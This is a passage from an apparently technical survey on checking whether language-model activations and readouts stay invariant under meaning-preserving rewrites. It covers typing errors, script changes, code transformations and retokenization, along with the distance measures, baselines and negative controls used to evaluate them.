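Typing errors sometimes change a prompt's meaning by producing other real words. The letters H and N are neighbours on an English keyboard, so one slip can turn "The stove is hot" into "The stove is not". The risk of changing the meaning grows with the number of errors. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), human judges compared prompts with their misspelled versions, 96 at each error rate. The meaning and the key information both survived in 88 prompts at a rate of 0.1, in 76 at 0.4 and in 68 at 0.7.

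Whether an edit is safe also depends on the concept. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) rewrites school maths problems by renaming characters or changing "$5" to "5 dollars", and discards any pair in which the change creates an ambiguity. Renaming a character doesn't affect the arithmetic, but when testing a readout of landmarks, replacing one name with another may remove the landmark it should detect.

### Checks and what they miss

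Researchers can check a retokenization by decoding the new tokens and comparing the bytes with the original text. A match shows that the text is the same, but not that the model can still read it. They must also give the model the new token IDs directly, because the tokenizer would turn a decoded string back into the canonical tokenization, making the two inputs identical.

Researchers can check a change of script by converting the text and then converting it back. Karne ran such round-trip tests on Serbian, from Latin to Cyrillic and back to Latin. Passing the test shows that the conversion lost no information, but the Cyrillic can still be wrong. In Serbian Latin, "nj" usually stands for the single Cyrillic letter њ, but in "injekcija" (injection) it stands for two letters, нј. A converter that always writes њ would misspell the word in Cyrillic and still convert it back to the correct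 Latin. Karne avoided this problem by starting from Cyrillic, which converts to Latin without such ambiguities.

Because code can be run, tests can check whether a rewritten program still gives the right outputs, at least on the inputs they cover. Such tests are needed because rewrites of code go wrong surprisingly often. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) applied 39 transformations to C and C++ functions. Earlier publications had presented all of them as preserving a program's behaviour, but when Hort and colleagues checked the results by hand, they found that 23 changed the behaviour of at least one function. One moved the definition of a counter inside a loop, so a second loop referred to a variable that no longer existed.

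Hort and colleagues checked up to 20 functions per transformation, which can miss rarer faults. A transformation that breaks one function in 20 would pass a check of 20 random functions 36% of the time. When Li and colleagues changed names, they had to update the tests to match and leave names from imported libraries unchanged. Tests also can't detect whether a new name is less informative. Renaming `is_prime` to `f` passes every test but removes a clue to the function's purpose, whereas changing the casing style keeps the words.

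A popular automatic check for ordinary prose compares sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for whole texts. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is used as a score for similarity of meaning, with 1 as the maximum. A high score can't establish that two texts mean the same thing. Karne's Serbian sentences scored above 0.95 across the two alphabets, but in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found a score of 0.96 between "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same instruction with "Administer" in place of "Withhold". The two studies used different embedding models, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. The software that Frias audited used such scores to catch changed instructions, and it approved all 56 of the meaning-breaking edits he tried.

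These scores can mislead because they depend heavily on shared words and topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white", which share nearly all their words but contradict each other. Even so, the two best of Frias's nine configurations distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90 when both shared equally many words with the original. But the best threshold varied with the overlap in wording, so no fixed cutoff worked well. Karne's case for the Serbian sentences doesn't need the embeddings, because the character map already supports it.

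People or language models can also judge whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. Tran had a large model, Llama-3.3-70B, compare 313 pairs of texts. It accepted every change of layout and 74% of the word-level changes, such as typing errors and synonyms. Tran also measured how many characters each rewrite had changed, to check that the judge wasn't just approving texts that looked nearly identical. The judge still made at least one clear mistake, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France".

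The question given to the judge matters. David and colleagues showed their judge a model's responses to a clean prompt and a misspelled one, and asked whether the model had treated them as the same request. The judge found that it had in 94.6% of 594 pairs, though only 76.6% of the responses were substantially the same. When asked for the capital of "Crance", for example, Llama-3.1-8B replied that the user probably meant France and answered "Paris". This shows that the model understood the prompt, which we need to know when testing invariance. It doesn't show that the misspelled prompt kept its meaning, because a model might guess correctly from a prompt that has lost it.

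In *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), students compared 800 exam questions with their rewritten versions and judged whether each pair had the same meaning and whether it had the same answer. On all four datasets, more pairs kept the answer than the meaning. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, 91% kept the answer and 87% kept the meaning. A judge who considers only the answer will therefore let through some changes of meaning. It would be better to ask judges about the concept under test, for example whether the text still claims that the Colosseum is in Rome.

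### Negative controls

To check that a test detects changes in the concept, researchers use a negative control, an edit about as large as the rewrite that does change the concept. Negative controls also test whether a judge recognizes changes in meaning. In Tran's study, the judge rated edits that deliberately changed the content as equivalent 15% of the time on average, compared with 67% for rewrites meant to keep the meaning.

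Matching the size of the edits is hard because reversing a claim often takes one word, while restating it faithfully in fresh words replaces most of them. Frias measured this with the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Natural reversals scored about 0.72 against the original and full restatements about 0.06. A readout that responds only to wording would treat the reversal as the closer match. When Frias compared close reversals with distant restatements, the embedding scores had an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases, meaning that in those cases they ranked every reversal above every restatement. With the overlap balanced, the same embedding models had AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.815.

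The balanced design crosses meaning with wording. For the instruction "Withhold the drug from patients with chest pain", it might look like this:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Withhold the medicine from patients with chest pain | Anyone whose chest hurts must not get this treatment |
| Opposite meaning | Administer the drug to patients with chest pain | Anyone whose chest hurts must get this treatment |

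Comparing within a column holds the amount of rewording roughly constant, but researchers need to measure the overlap rather than assume it matches. In Frias's first set, which was written by hand, two groups that were meant to match had overlaps of 0.72 and 0.52.

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists edits that change a sentence's meaning but keep almost all the wording. They change which noun an adjective describes ("a red car and a blue house" becomes "a blue car and a red house"), change who does what to whom, or add or move a negation. The first two can keep every word, so they are good controls for a change of word order. *Sentence Smith* (2025) automates such edits. The software turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, alters the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. A separate model then checks that the intended change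 was made.

Controls, which are edits meant to change the meaning, can also fail by leaving it unchanged. *FaithformBench* (2026) used a language model to change what 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning stated. Three other models then judged the edits, and on average they rated 97.8% as having changed the meaning. Human checkers agreed with one of those models in 95.9% of the cases they reviewed.

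### A test set for one concept

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a direction meant to represent truth survives changes in presentation. A small test set could start from the sentence "The Colosseum is in Rome."

| Version | Text | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | The same sentence, with "Colosseum" cut in other places | Decode and compare bytes |
| Lower case | the colosseum is in rome. | Look for names that are also ordinary words |
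| Typing error | The Colosseim is in Rome. | Confirm that the model still places the "Colosseim" in Rome |
| Template | Note: The Colosseum is in Rome. | Find the original sentence unchanged inside |
| Word order | In Rome the Colosseum is. | Ask human judges |
| Paraphrase | Rome is home to the Colosseum. | Ask human judges |
| Control: other city | The Colosseum is in Paris. | Look up the fact |
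| Control: negation | The Colosseum is not in Rome. | Confirm that "not" is the only addition |

The checks will remove some items. In lower case, "rome" still reads as the city, but "nice" and "reading", which are also cities, become ordinary words. The word-order version sounds odd, but unlike many inversions it still works when "not" is added. It also ends in a different word from the original, which is useful because Marks and Tegmark found that activations sometimes group by the last word.

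Each control makes the sentence false, and applying both makes it true again: "The Colosseum is not in Paris." With the original, this gives four sentences, two true and two false. A readout that responds to familiar pairs of names will give the two Rome sentences similar scores, and one that responds to "not" will do the same for the two negated sentences. A readout for truth should score "is in Rome" and "is not in Paris" above the other two. With only the first control, the researcher could not tell whether a readout responds to truth or to familiar pairs of names.

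The researcher should apply all six rewrites to each of the four statements. Including the unchanged statements, that makes 28 texts per landmark, or 2,800 for a hundred landmarks. Cities should be swapped between pairs of landmarks, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" also appears and each city occurs equally often in true and false statements. If the researcher fits a readout on part of the set, all 28 texts about a landmark should be either in that part or held out together. Otherwise the readout could do well on a rewrite just because it was fitted on the original.

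For each text, the researcher should record the number of tokens, the perplexity per byte and the city the model outputs for that landmark. The template version moves the sentence to later positions, so it needs a control version in which unrelated text of the same length comes before the sentence. The researcher should remove ambiguous texts before seeing any readout scores, because it is tempting to call a text ambiguous when the readout failed on it.

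## Measuring how far the activations move

After checking the rewrites, a researcher can measure how much each one changes the model's activations. This usually means choosing one or more layers and a token position that exists in both versions of a text, computing a distance between the two activations, and comparing it with a baseline. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a representation look more or less stable than it is.

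### Choosing a position

If a rewrite affects a single word, the natural place to compare activations is the word's last token, because it is the only one of the word's tokens that can draw on the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word emerges at this position. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, use the same position to compare a word given as one token with the same word split into two. Li and colleagues do much the same for code, using the last token of each stretch their rewrites changed.

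Two versions of a whole prompt can be compared at the last token or at the marker that closes the user's turn, since both versions have these, but the result depends on how far away the edit was. David and colleagues found that a typing error ten tokens before the closing marker rotated the activation at the marker by 4.7°, while replacing the final question mark with a slash, one token before the marker, rotated it by 26.4°. Typing errors rotated the activation at the misspelled word itself by 43° to 56° on average. Two kinds of edit can therefore be compared fairly only if both are equally far from the point of measurement.

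Averaging over all tokens avoids the need to match positions, but the first token of a prompt often has an enormous activation regardless of the text, and this can dominate the average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that plain averages gave a cosine of about 1.000 for nearly any pair of words, even random ones, until the researchers left out the first token. For example, suppose the first activation has length 1,000 and is the same in every prompt, while nine others have length 10. Even if those nine all point in one direction in one prompt and in a perpendicular direction in another, the averages have a cosine of 0.992.

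Averages also give more weight to words that the tokenizer cuts into more pieces. "The Colosseum is in the city of" has about ten tokens, four of them from "Colosseum". Suppose a readout for landmarks scores 1 on each of those four and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.40. If we split "Colosseum" into nine letters and each letter also scores 1, the average rises to 0.60, even though the readout scores each part of the prompt as before. Averaging over only the last token of each word gives 1/7 in both cases.

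This effect can be large. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, studied questions that mix English with another language. They measured how much closer each mixed question was to its English version than to its version in the other language, averaging over the question's tokens and excluding the template around it. Questions with English grammar were closer to English than questions with the other language's grammar, but they also contained more English tokens (59% against 40%). When Park and colleagues kept only questions with between 40% and 60% English tokens, the difference between the two groups in one model fell from 1.30 to 0.58 on their scale, so grammar still mattered, but the mix of tokens had made its effect look much larger.

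Taking the maximum over tokens preserves a signal that appears in only one or two places, though a longer text has more chances of a high value by chance alone. No single method is best for every concept. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics in company-related text, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) compared 19 methods on 17 concepts and found that the best one beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 AUROC on concepts of medium difficulty. A researcher who can no longer detect a concept at the last token should therefore check other positions before concluding that the model has lost it.

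### Choosing a layer

Different tokens select different vectors at the input, so comparing activations at that point mostly shows that the tokens differ. In Li and colleagues' code experiments, the cosine similarity between the original and rewritten versions began near 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers and dropped again at the last layer. For a few spacing rules, the similarity stayed low even in the middle layers, and these rules were among those that most often changed whether the model's answer was correct.

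Busigin and Pinter read activations at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer reshapes them for predicting the next token. They also checked that the cosine at this layer is related to the model's behaviour. In Llama-2-7B, they ranked words by the cosine between their split and unsplit versions. In the top fifth, the model's most likely next token was the same for both versions 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. Few studies include such a check, and without one it is hard to know whether a cosine of 0.8 is high or low.

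Raw distances are hard to compare between layers because activations differ in length from layer to layer. Doubling every activation doubles every distance but leaves every angle the same. Jain and colleagues found that during the training of OLMo-2-7B, the average shift caused by retokenization stabilised in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew. But the last layer differs from the one before only by a normalisation step, which rescales the activations, so the growth may partly reflect the change of scale. Angles would compare the two layers better.

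Searching for the best layer also makes a false positive more likely. If each of 32 layers had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by accident, at least one would pass 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for this by shuffling which texts belong together, finding the best layer's score for the shuffled pairs, and repeating this many times. The best score on the real pairs has to beat those shuffled maxima. A simpler solution is to choose the layer on one set of texts and measure on another.

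### Displacement, angle and chord

Suppose a researcher makes $S$ rewrites of one text. Let $h_0$ be the activation for the original and $h_k$ the activation for rewrite $k$, each with $D$ numbers. The displacement is $x_k = h_k - h_0$. Jain and colleagues summarise the displacements by the length of their mean and by their variance:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} x_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{(D-1)S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\|x_k - \bar{x}\|^2 .$$

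Two invented examples with $D = 2$ and four rewrites show why both are needed.

| Displacements | Length of mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (3, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3), (0, −3) | 0 | 9 |

In the top row, the mean is (2, 0). Each displacement differs from it by 1 on both axes, which gives a squared distance of 2, so the variance is 8/4 = 2. These rewrites push the activation in a common direction, and a researcher could subtract that push. In the bottom row, every rewrite moves the activation by 3, but the movements cancel, so the mean alone would not reveal them. Chance can also produce what looks like a common push. Thirty displacements of length 1 in random directions average to a vector of length about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18.

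For a single rewrite, many researchers report the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two activations. David and colleagues prefer the angle itself. If both activations have length $R$, the straight line between their tips, called the chord, has length

$$\|h_1 - h_0\| = 2R\sin(\theta/2).$$

An angle of 10° gives a chord of $0.17R$ and an angle of 30° gives $0.52R$, about three times as long. The cosines, 0.985 and 0.866, look much closer together. The chord also limits how much a linear readout's score can change, which is at most the chord times the length of the readout's direction. These chord values assume that the two activations have equal lengths, and David and colleagues found that typing errors left the length roughly unchanged. For rewrites that change the length, researchers should report the lengths as well.

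### Overlap between active features

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead compare the sets of features active in the two versions, using the Jaccard similarity $J$ that Frias computed for shared words. Suppose each version activates 50 features and the two share 37. Together they activate 50 + 50 − 37 = 63 different features, so $J$ = 37/63, or about 0.59, even though 74% of each version's features are also active in the other. A difference in the sizes of the sets also limits $J$. If one version activates 50 features and the other only 25, $J$ cannot exceed 0.5, even if all 25 are among the 50.

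Karne used this measure at the last token of Serbian and English sentences, counting a feature as active if its value was above 0.1. With this cutoff, a feature that drops from 0.11 to 0.09 counts as lost, but one that drops from 10 to 0.11 counts as kept, so some researchers also measure how activity is redistributed among features.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis tests whether, across many prompts, those that share a concept have similar activations. Opiełka and colleagues applied it to attention heads. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of seven concepts, such as antonyms and translation, with three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in one other language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They then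 made a table with a 1 for each pair that shared a concept and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the cosines and the table's entries, counting each pair once.

Here is an invented example with four prompts, covering antonyms and translation in an open-ended and a multiple-choice format. Four prompts make six pairs.

| Pair | Cosine | Rank | Same concept | Same format |
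|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Translation open, translation choice | 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Antonym open, translation open | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym choice, translation choice | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym open, translation choice | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Antonym choice, translation open | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the concept column, the two 1s share the top two ranks, so each gets 5.5, and the four 0s each get 2.5. The correlation between these ranks and the ranks of the cosines is $12/\sqrt{17.5 \times 12}$, or 0.83. The same calculation for format gives 0, so this head groups prompts by concept rather than by format.

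The head orders the pairs perfectly but scores 0.83 because the table contains many ties. In Opiełka and colleagues' design, where about 14% of pairs share a concept, a perfect ordering would score only about 0.60, so a head that scores 0.5 is close to the maximum. The 1,050 prompts make about 550,000 pairs, but these are far from independent because each prompt appears in 1,049 of them. To test whether a score could be due to chance, researchers should shuffle the concept labels among the prompts rather than treat each pair as a separate observation.

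A low score doesn't show that the concept is missing, so the method is better at finding components that group texts by concept than at proving that a model has none. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the method can mislead when some features affect the activations much more than others. If a head's output varies much more with format than with concept, format will determine the cosines, even if a probe can read the concept perfectly. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly shows mathematically that simple linear networks that compute the same function can have very different similarity matrices, unless a further constraint allows only one. Another approach is to split the variance of the activations into shares due to content and to the wrapper.

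### What to compare the number with

The most basic baseline is the similarity between unrelated texts. In many models it is well above 0 because all activations point in roughly the same direction. Park and colleagues found that the average cosine between unrelated questions ranged from 0.79 to 0.98 across ten models. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports background similarities from 0.491 to 0.997 for twelve smaller models.

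The baseline depends on the position as well as the model. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), activations at the end of different prompts had an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama model, while the average was about 0.87 in the two largest Llama models Park and colleagues tested. The models and texts differed, but part of the gap is probably because Park and colleagues averaged over tokens, which cancels differences between tokens and keeps what they have in common. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline with the same model, layer and position as in their own test, rather than take it from another study.

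Park and colleagues correct a cosine $s$ for the unrelated baseline $\mu$ with

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu}{1 - \mu},$$

which gives 0 for a rewrite no more similar than an unrelated text and 1 for identical directions. The invented numbers below show three models in which a rewrite has the same cosine with the original. The negative control puts "Paris" in place of "Rome".

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
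|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated text | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Negative control | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Rewrite, corrected | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

In model A, the activation for the rewritten text stays close to the original, and changing the meaning moves it further. In model B, the same cosine of 0.90 is almost uninformative, because any other text would score 0.89. Model C passes the comparison with unrelated texts but fails the negative control, because changing the city moves the activation less than the harmless rewrite does. Its cosine may be high only because both versions are about the Colosseum.

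The correction magnifies small differences when $\mu$ is close to 1. For the model with the highest baseline in Park and colleagues' study, $1 - \mu$ is 0.021, so a difference of 0.01 in the raw cosine becomes 0.48 after correction. Small errors in the baseline grow just as much. The unrelated texts should have the same length and layout as the originals, or the baseline will be too low and every rewrite will look stable.

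For SAE features, the baseline needs to be measured, because calculating it from random sets gives far too low a figure. Two random sets of 50 from the 65,536 features in Karne's autoencoders would share 0.04 features on average, a Jaccard similarity of practically zero. But unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets had a similarity of 0.28, which for sets of 50 means sharing about 22 features. Many features evidently respond to things that most sentences have in common.

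Another useful baseline is a different rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as a paraphrase. Karne found an average similarity of 0.58 between the same sentence in the two alphabets, and about 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase in one alphabet. So changing the alphabet changes the features about as much as rewording does. Without the paraphrases, a reader might conclude from the 0.58 that the model treats the alphabets quite differently.

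Negative controls are the most demanding comparison because they share most of their words with the original. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compares questions about a person with paraphrases of those questions and with nearly identical questions about someone else. The paraphrases' activations were clearly closer to those of the original questions, so in this case the activations reflected more than wording.

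### Small movements that matter and large ones that do not

None of these measures isolates movement along a readout's direction, which is the only movement that changes the readout's score. Suppose a readout for truth uses only the first axis, with true statements at 1, false ones at −1 and a threshold of 0. A true statement has the activation (1, 10, 0). One rewrite moves it to (−0.2, 10, 0), a distance of 1.2. The cosine is 0.993, but the readout now classifies the statement as false. Another rewrite moves it to (1, 0, 10), a distance of 14.1. The cosine is 0.01, about as different as two directions normally get, but the score is still 1.

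Large harmless movements are easy to produce in a real model because its activations have thousands of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. In David and colleagues' misspelled question about the capital of "Crance", the typing errors rotated the activation at the end of the user's turn by 44.2°, more than the average angle of 34.6° between different prompts, but the model still answered "Paris".

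Researchers should therefore report the displacement along the readout's direction as well as the total distance, and compare that displacement with the gap between positive and negative cases. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) also use displacements to find the directions themselves. They collect displacements from edits that change the meaning and edits that keep it, then learn a set of directions from which a few at a time can reconstruct the changes of meaning. Training penalizes any response to the edits that keep the meaning, so a weak response to those same edits is expected. The directions also separated the two kinds of edit for types of rewrite left out of training, which is better evidence.

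## Testing with the same text cut into different tokens

Retokenization is the cleanest of the rewrites because it leaves the text unchanged. Researchers have measured how well models answer retokenized questions, and then looked for the point inside the models where the fragments are recombined into words.

### How well models cope

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to answer requests) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model the questions as canonical tokens, as canonical tokens randomly split into smaller ones, and as single characters. The table shows how much of its canonical score each model kept on average.

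| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

People usually quote this study's top-row figures, which are for the most robust model. The weaker models' averages overstate their robustness, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model can pick the right option by luck. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its original score, but guessing would have kept 29%, so only about a fifth of its lead over guessing survived. Qwen lost 3.6 points on the same questions.

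Zheng and colleagues randomly skipped some of the tokenizer's merges to split text into token sequences of many lengths, and found that performance generally fell as the sequences grew longer. All three models lost less performance when they could write out an answer than when they had to reply with a single letter. This may be because models write their answers in canonical tokens, so after a few words they have some normally tokenized text to continue from.

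Some tasks become easier when the text is retokenized, which couldn't happen if the model were exactly invariant to retokenization. When Llama-3.1-8B received words as single characters, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, and its accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. Arithmetic improved even more. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy on ten-digit sums and differences from 36.5% to 70.2%.

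A model may recognise the words in a prompt even when its output is garbled. Base models, which have not had instruction tuning, write near-gibberish such as "I aam glade tio hear" when the prompt is split into single-character tokens. But when Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a retokenized word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. They also showed both models a misspelled word in canonical tokens next to the correct word in unusual tokens, and asked which one contained the misspelling. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The likely explanation is that both models recognise the word but treat it as badly spelled, and the base model then continues in the same style.

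A training experiment supports this. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on requests and responses, then gave it prompts split into single characters. When a template separated request from response, 79% of the words in its output were common English words, compared with 7% without the template. The base model could still identify the words, so a researcher who judged it by its output alone might have wrongly concluded that retokenization had destroyed them.

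### Other languages and other training

These results are for English, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* extends the test to 27 languages and six tasks. When the text was divided into tokens at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its average score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When it was divided into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, so which model was most robust depended on how the text was divided.

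Performance in English, French and Russian held up fairly well in Qwen and Gemma as the text was split into smaller tokens, while Basque and Dutch lost much more. The study links these differences to fragmentation, the number of tokens per word in the canonical tokenization. The researchers also tested this link on individual science questions in four languages, using a logistic regression. Questions with more fragmented words were more likely to fail after retokenization in English and Chinese, with coefficients of −1.11 and −0.97, but the coefficients for Basque and Italian were only −0.14 and −0.15. The evidence for the link therefore comes largely from comparisons between languages, which also differ in how much text the models were trained on.

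A model can look robust in a language because its tokenizer leaves few other ways to divide the text. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid divisions. Gemma's tokenizer allows around $10^{60}$. On science questions in Gujarati, a random division lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2. For this reason, the researchers left Gujarati and several similar languages out of their main comparison.

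They also tested only divisions within 5% of the canonical length, to check whether the damage came from longer prompts rather than unfamiliar tokens. When the new sequence was no shorter than the canonical one, accuracy still fell by an average of 2.8 points across 24 languages, with a drop of 0.1 points in English and 7.8 in Hungarian. Length therefore can't explain all of the damage, but this test doesn't show how much it contributes. A word that is a single token can only change by being split, which makes the prompt longer, so divisions of nearly the canonical length probably leave most such words intact.

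The same study also tested activations. The researchers took a sentence's activation at the last token in the last layer and looked for the most similar activation among sentences in another language. Retokenization made the correct translation harder to find in all three models. The effect was largest for Thai, and generally smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for the European languages. But the meaning may have been easier to match in earlier layers, because the last layer is most directly involved in predicting the next token.

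Training can reduce this sensitivity. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. When fine-tuned on canonical tokens, the model lost 29.8% of its accuracy on test questions divided into tokens at random, but when fine-tuned on random divisions, it kept almost the same accuracy however finely the questions were cut.

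The multilingual study found a smaller effect. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, with 30 copies of each, most of them randomly divided into tokens, and tested it in all the languages. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random divisions. The relative loss from retokenization barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, so the model got better at the questions but no less sensitive to how they were divided. The two studies used different models, tasks and amounts of training, any of which could explain the disagreement.

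### Activations over the course of training

Jain and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark, gave each canonical token a 50% chance of being split, and measured the displacement at the last token of the prompt. In the early and middle layers, the mean displacement and its variance shrank during pretraining, then levelled off above zero. One would expect this if the model were gradually learning that different divisions contain the same text. In the last layer, however, the mean displacement grew.

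As noted earlier, this growth may come from the normalisation that separates the last layer from the one before. The normalisation rescales an activation $h$ of $D$ numbers to

$$h' = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\|h\|}\,h .$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learned list of factors, one for each of the $D$ numbers. If every factor is 1, every normalised activation has length $\sqrt{D}$, which is 64 when $D$ is 4,096. The invented numbers below show how displacement can then shrink when measured before the normalisation but grow when measured after it. For simplicity, both versions of the prompt have activations of equal length.

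| Stage of training | Length before | Angle between versions | Displacement before | Displacement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 20° | 17.4 | 22.2 |
| Late | 20 | 30° | 10.4 | 33.1 |

In this example, the displacement in the earlier layer falls only because the activations get shorter, even though their directions move further apart. Displacement in the last layer can also rise while the angle before the normalisation stays the same, if the factors in $\gamma$ grow during training. Plotting the angles at each stage of training would help tell these cases apart.

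With typing errors, too, the mean displacement levelled off in every layer except the last, where it grew, so the growth is not specific to unfamiliar tokens. It could reflect a general change in the scale of the last layer. Measuring the distance between unrelated prompts at each stage would test this.

Jain and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on distances. They gave the model a Wikipedia passage split randomly into tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and told it that the two were identical. They then measured the average surprisal ($-\log P$) of the tokens in the second copy. It was about 2.5 without a first copy and about 0.06 with the retokenized one, which correspond to probabilities of about 8% and 94% for the correct next token. Earlier versions of the model benefited less from the retokenized copy, so this ability developed during pretraining.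 The test shows that the model can match different divisions of the same text, but it could do this by spelling alone, copying "probable" after seeing "prob" and "able" without knowing what the word means.

### Early evidence for an inner lexicon

Earlier work had suggested that models rebuild whole words from fragments. *From Tokens to Words* took words that are normally one token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama-2-7B, the paper compared the activation at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the original word's vector was the closest for more than 80% of the words. It was the closest in at least one layer for 93.2% of them, but this is a lenient standard because the model has 32 layers.

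Words that always take several tokens have no input vector of their own to compare against. For these, the researchers copied the activation at the word's last token into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from any single layer, the model repeated at most 64% of the words, and it failed on 22.6% whichever layer was used. They describe the words that a model can rebuild as its inner lexicon, which would be larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but still incomplete.

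The researchers also traced how the model rebuilds a split word. The last piece of the word attends strongly to the piece before it in the first two or three layers, and very little after that. The MLPs then add vectors that point towards the whole word. To test whether these vectors matter, the researchers split the names of countries in two and asked for their capitals. Llama-2-7B answered correctly 95% of the time with whole names and 88% with split ones. Removing the MLP outputs that pointed to the country's name, about 5% of the total, lowered accuracy on split names to 41%. Removing the same number of random outputs lowered it only to 74%, so most of the drop came from removing those particular outputs.

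In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found different evidence of the same process. They trained linear probes to identify a token and its neighbours from one activation. At the last token of a long word, or of a name like "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the token at that position. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model erases information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name.

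The evidence for erasure is indirect. The probes were trained on tokens of all kinds, so at the last tokens of words the information might have moved to directions that the probes didn't use. A new probe trained only on those last tokens would test this. Erasure also worked poorly for finding the words a model has learned. When Feucht and colleagues used it to extract a list of words and names from Llama-2-7b, they recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts.

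### Scoring word recovery

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, applied the idea to whole questions in single characters. They first measured how many of the canonical tokens they could read from the activations. At layer $\ell$ and character position $j$, they compared the activation with the input vectors of all tokens, which form the rows of a matrix $W_{\text{embed}}$:

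$$p_j^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_{\text{embed}}\, h_j^{(\ell)}\right).$$

They kept the five tokens with the highest values at each position, and pooled them over the whole question into a set $P^{(\ell)}$. If $T$ is the set of different tokens in the canonical version, the recovery score is

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|T \cap P^{(\ell)}|}{|T|}.$$

Suppose "What is natural gas?" has five canonical tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. If the pooled set at some layer contains "What", "gas" and the question mark but not "is" or "natural", the score is 3/5. The question mark counts even though there was nothing to rebuild, since it is a single character in both versions.

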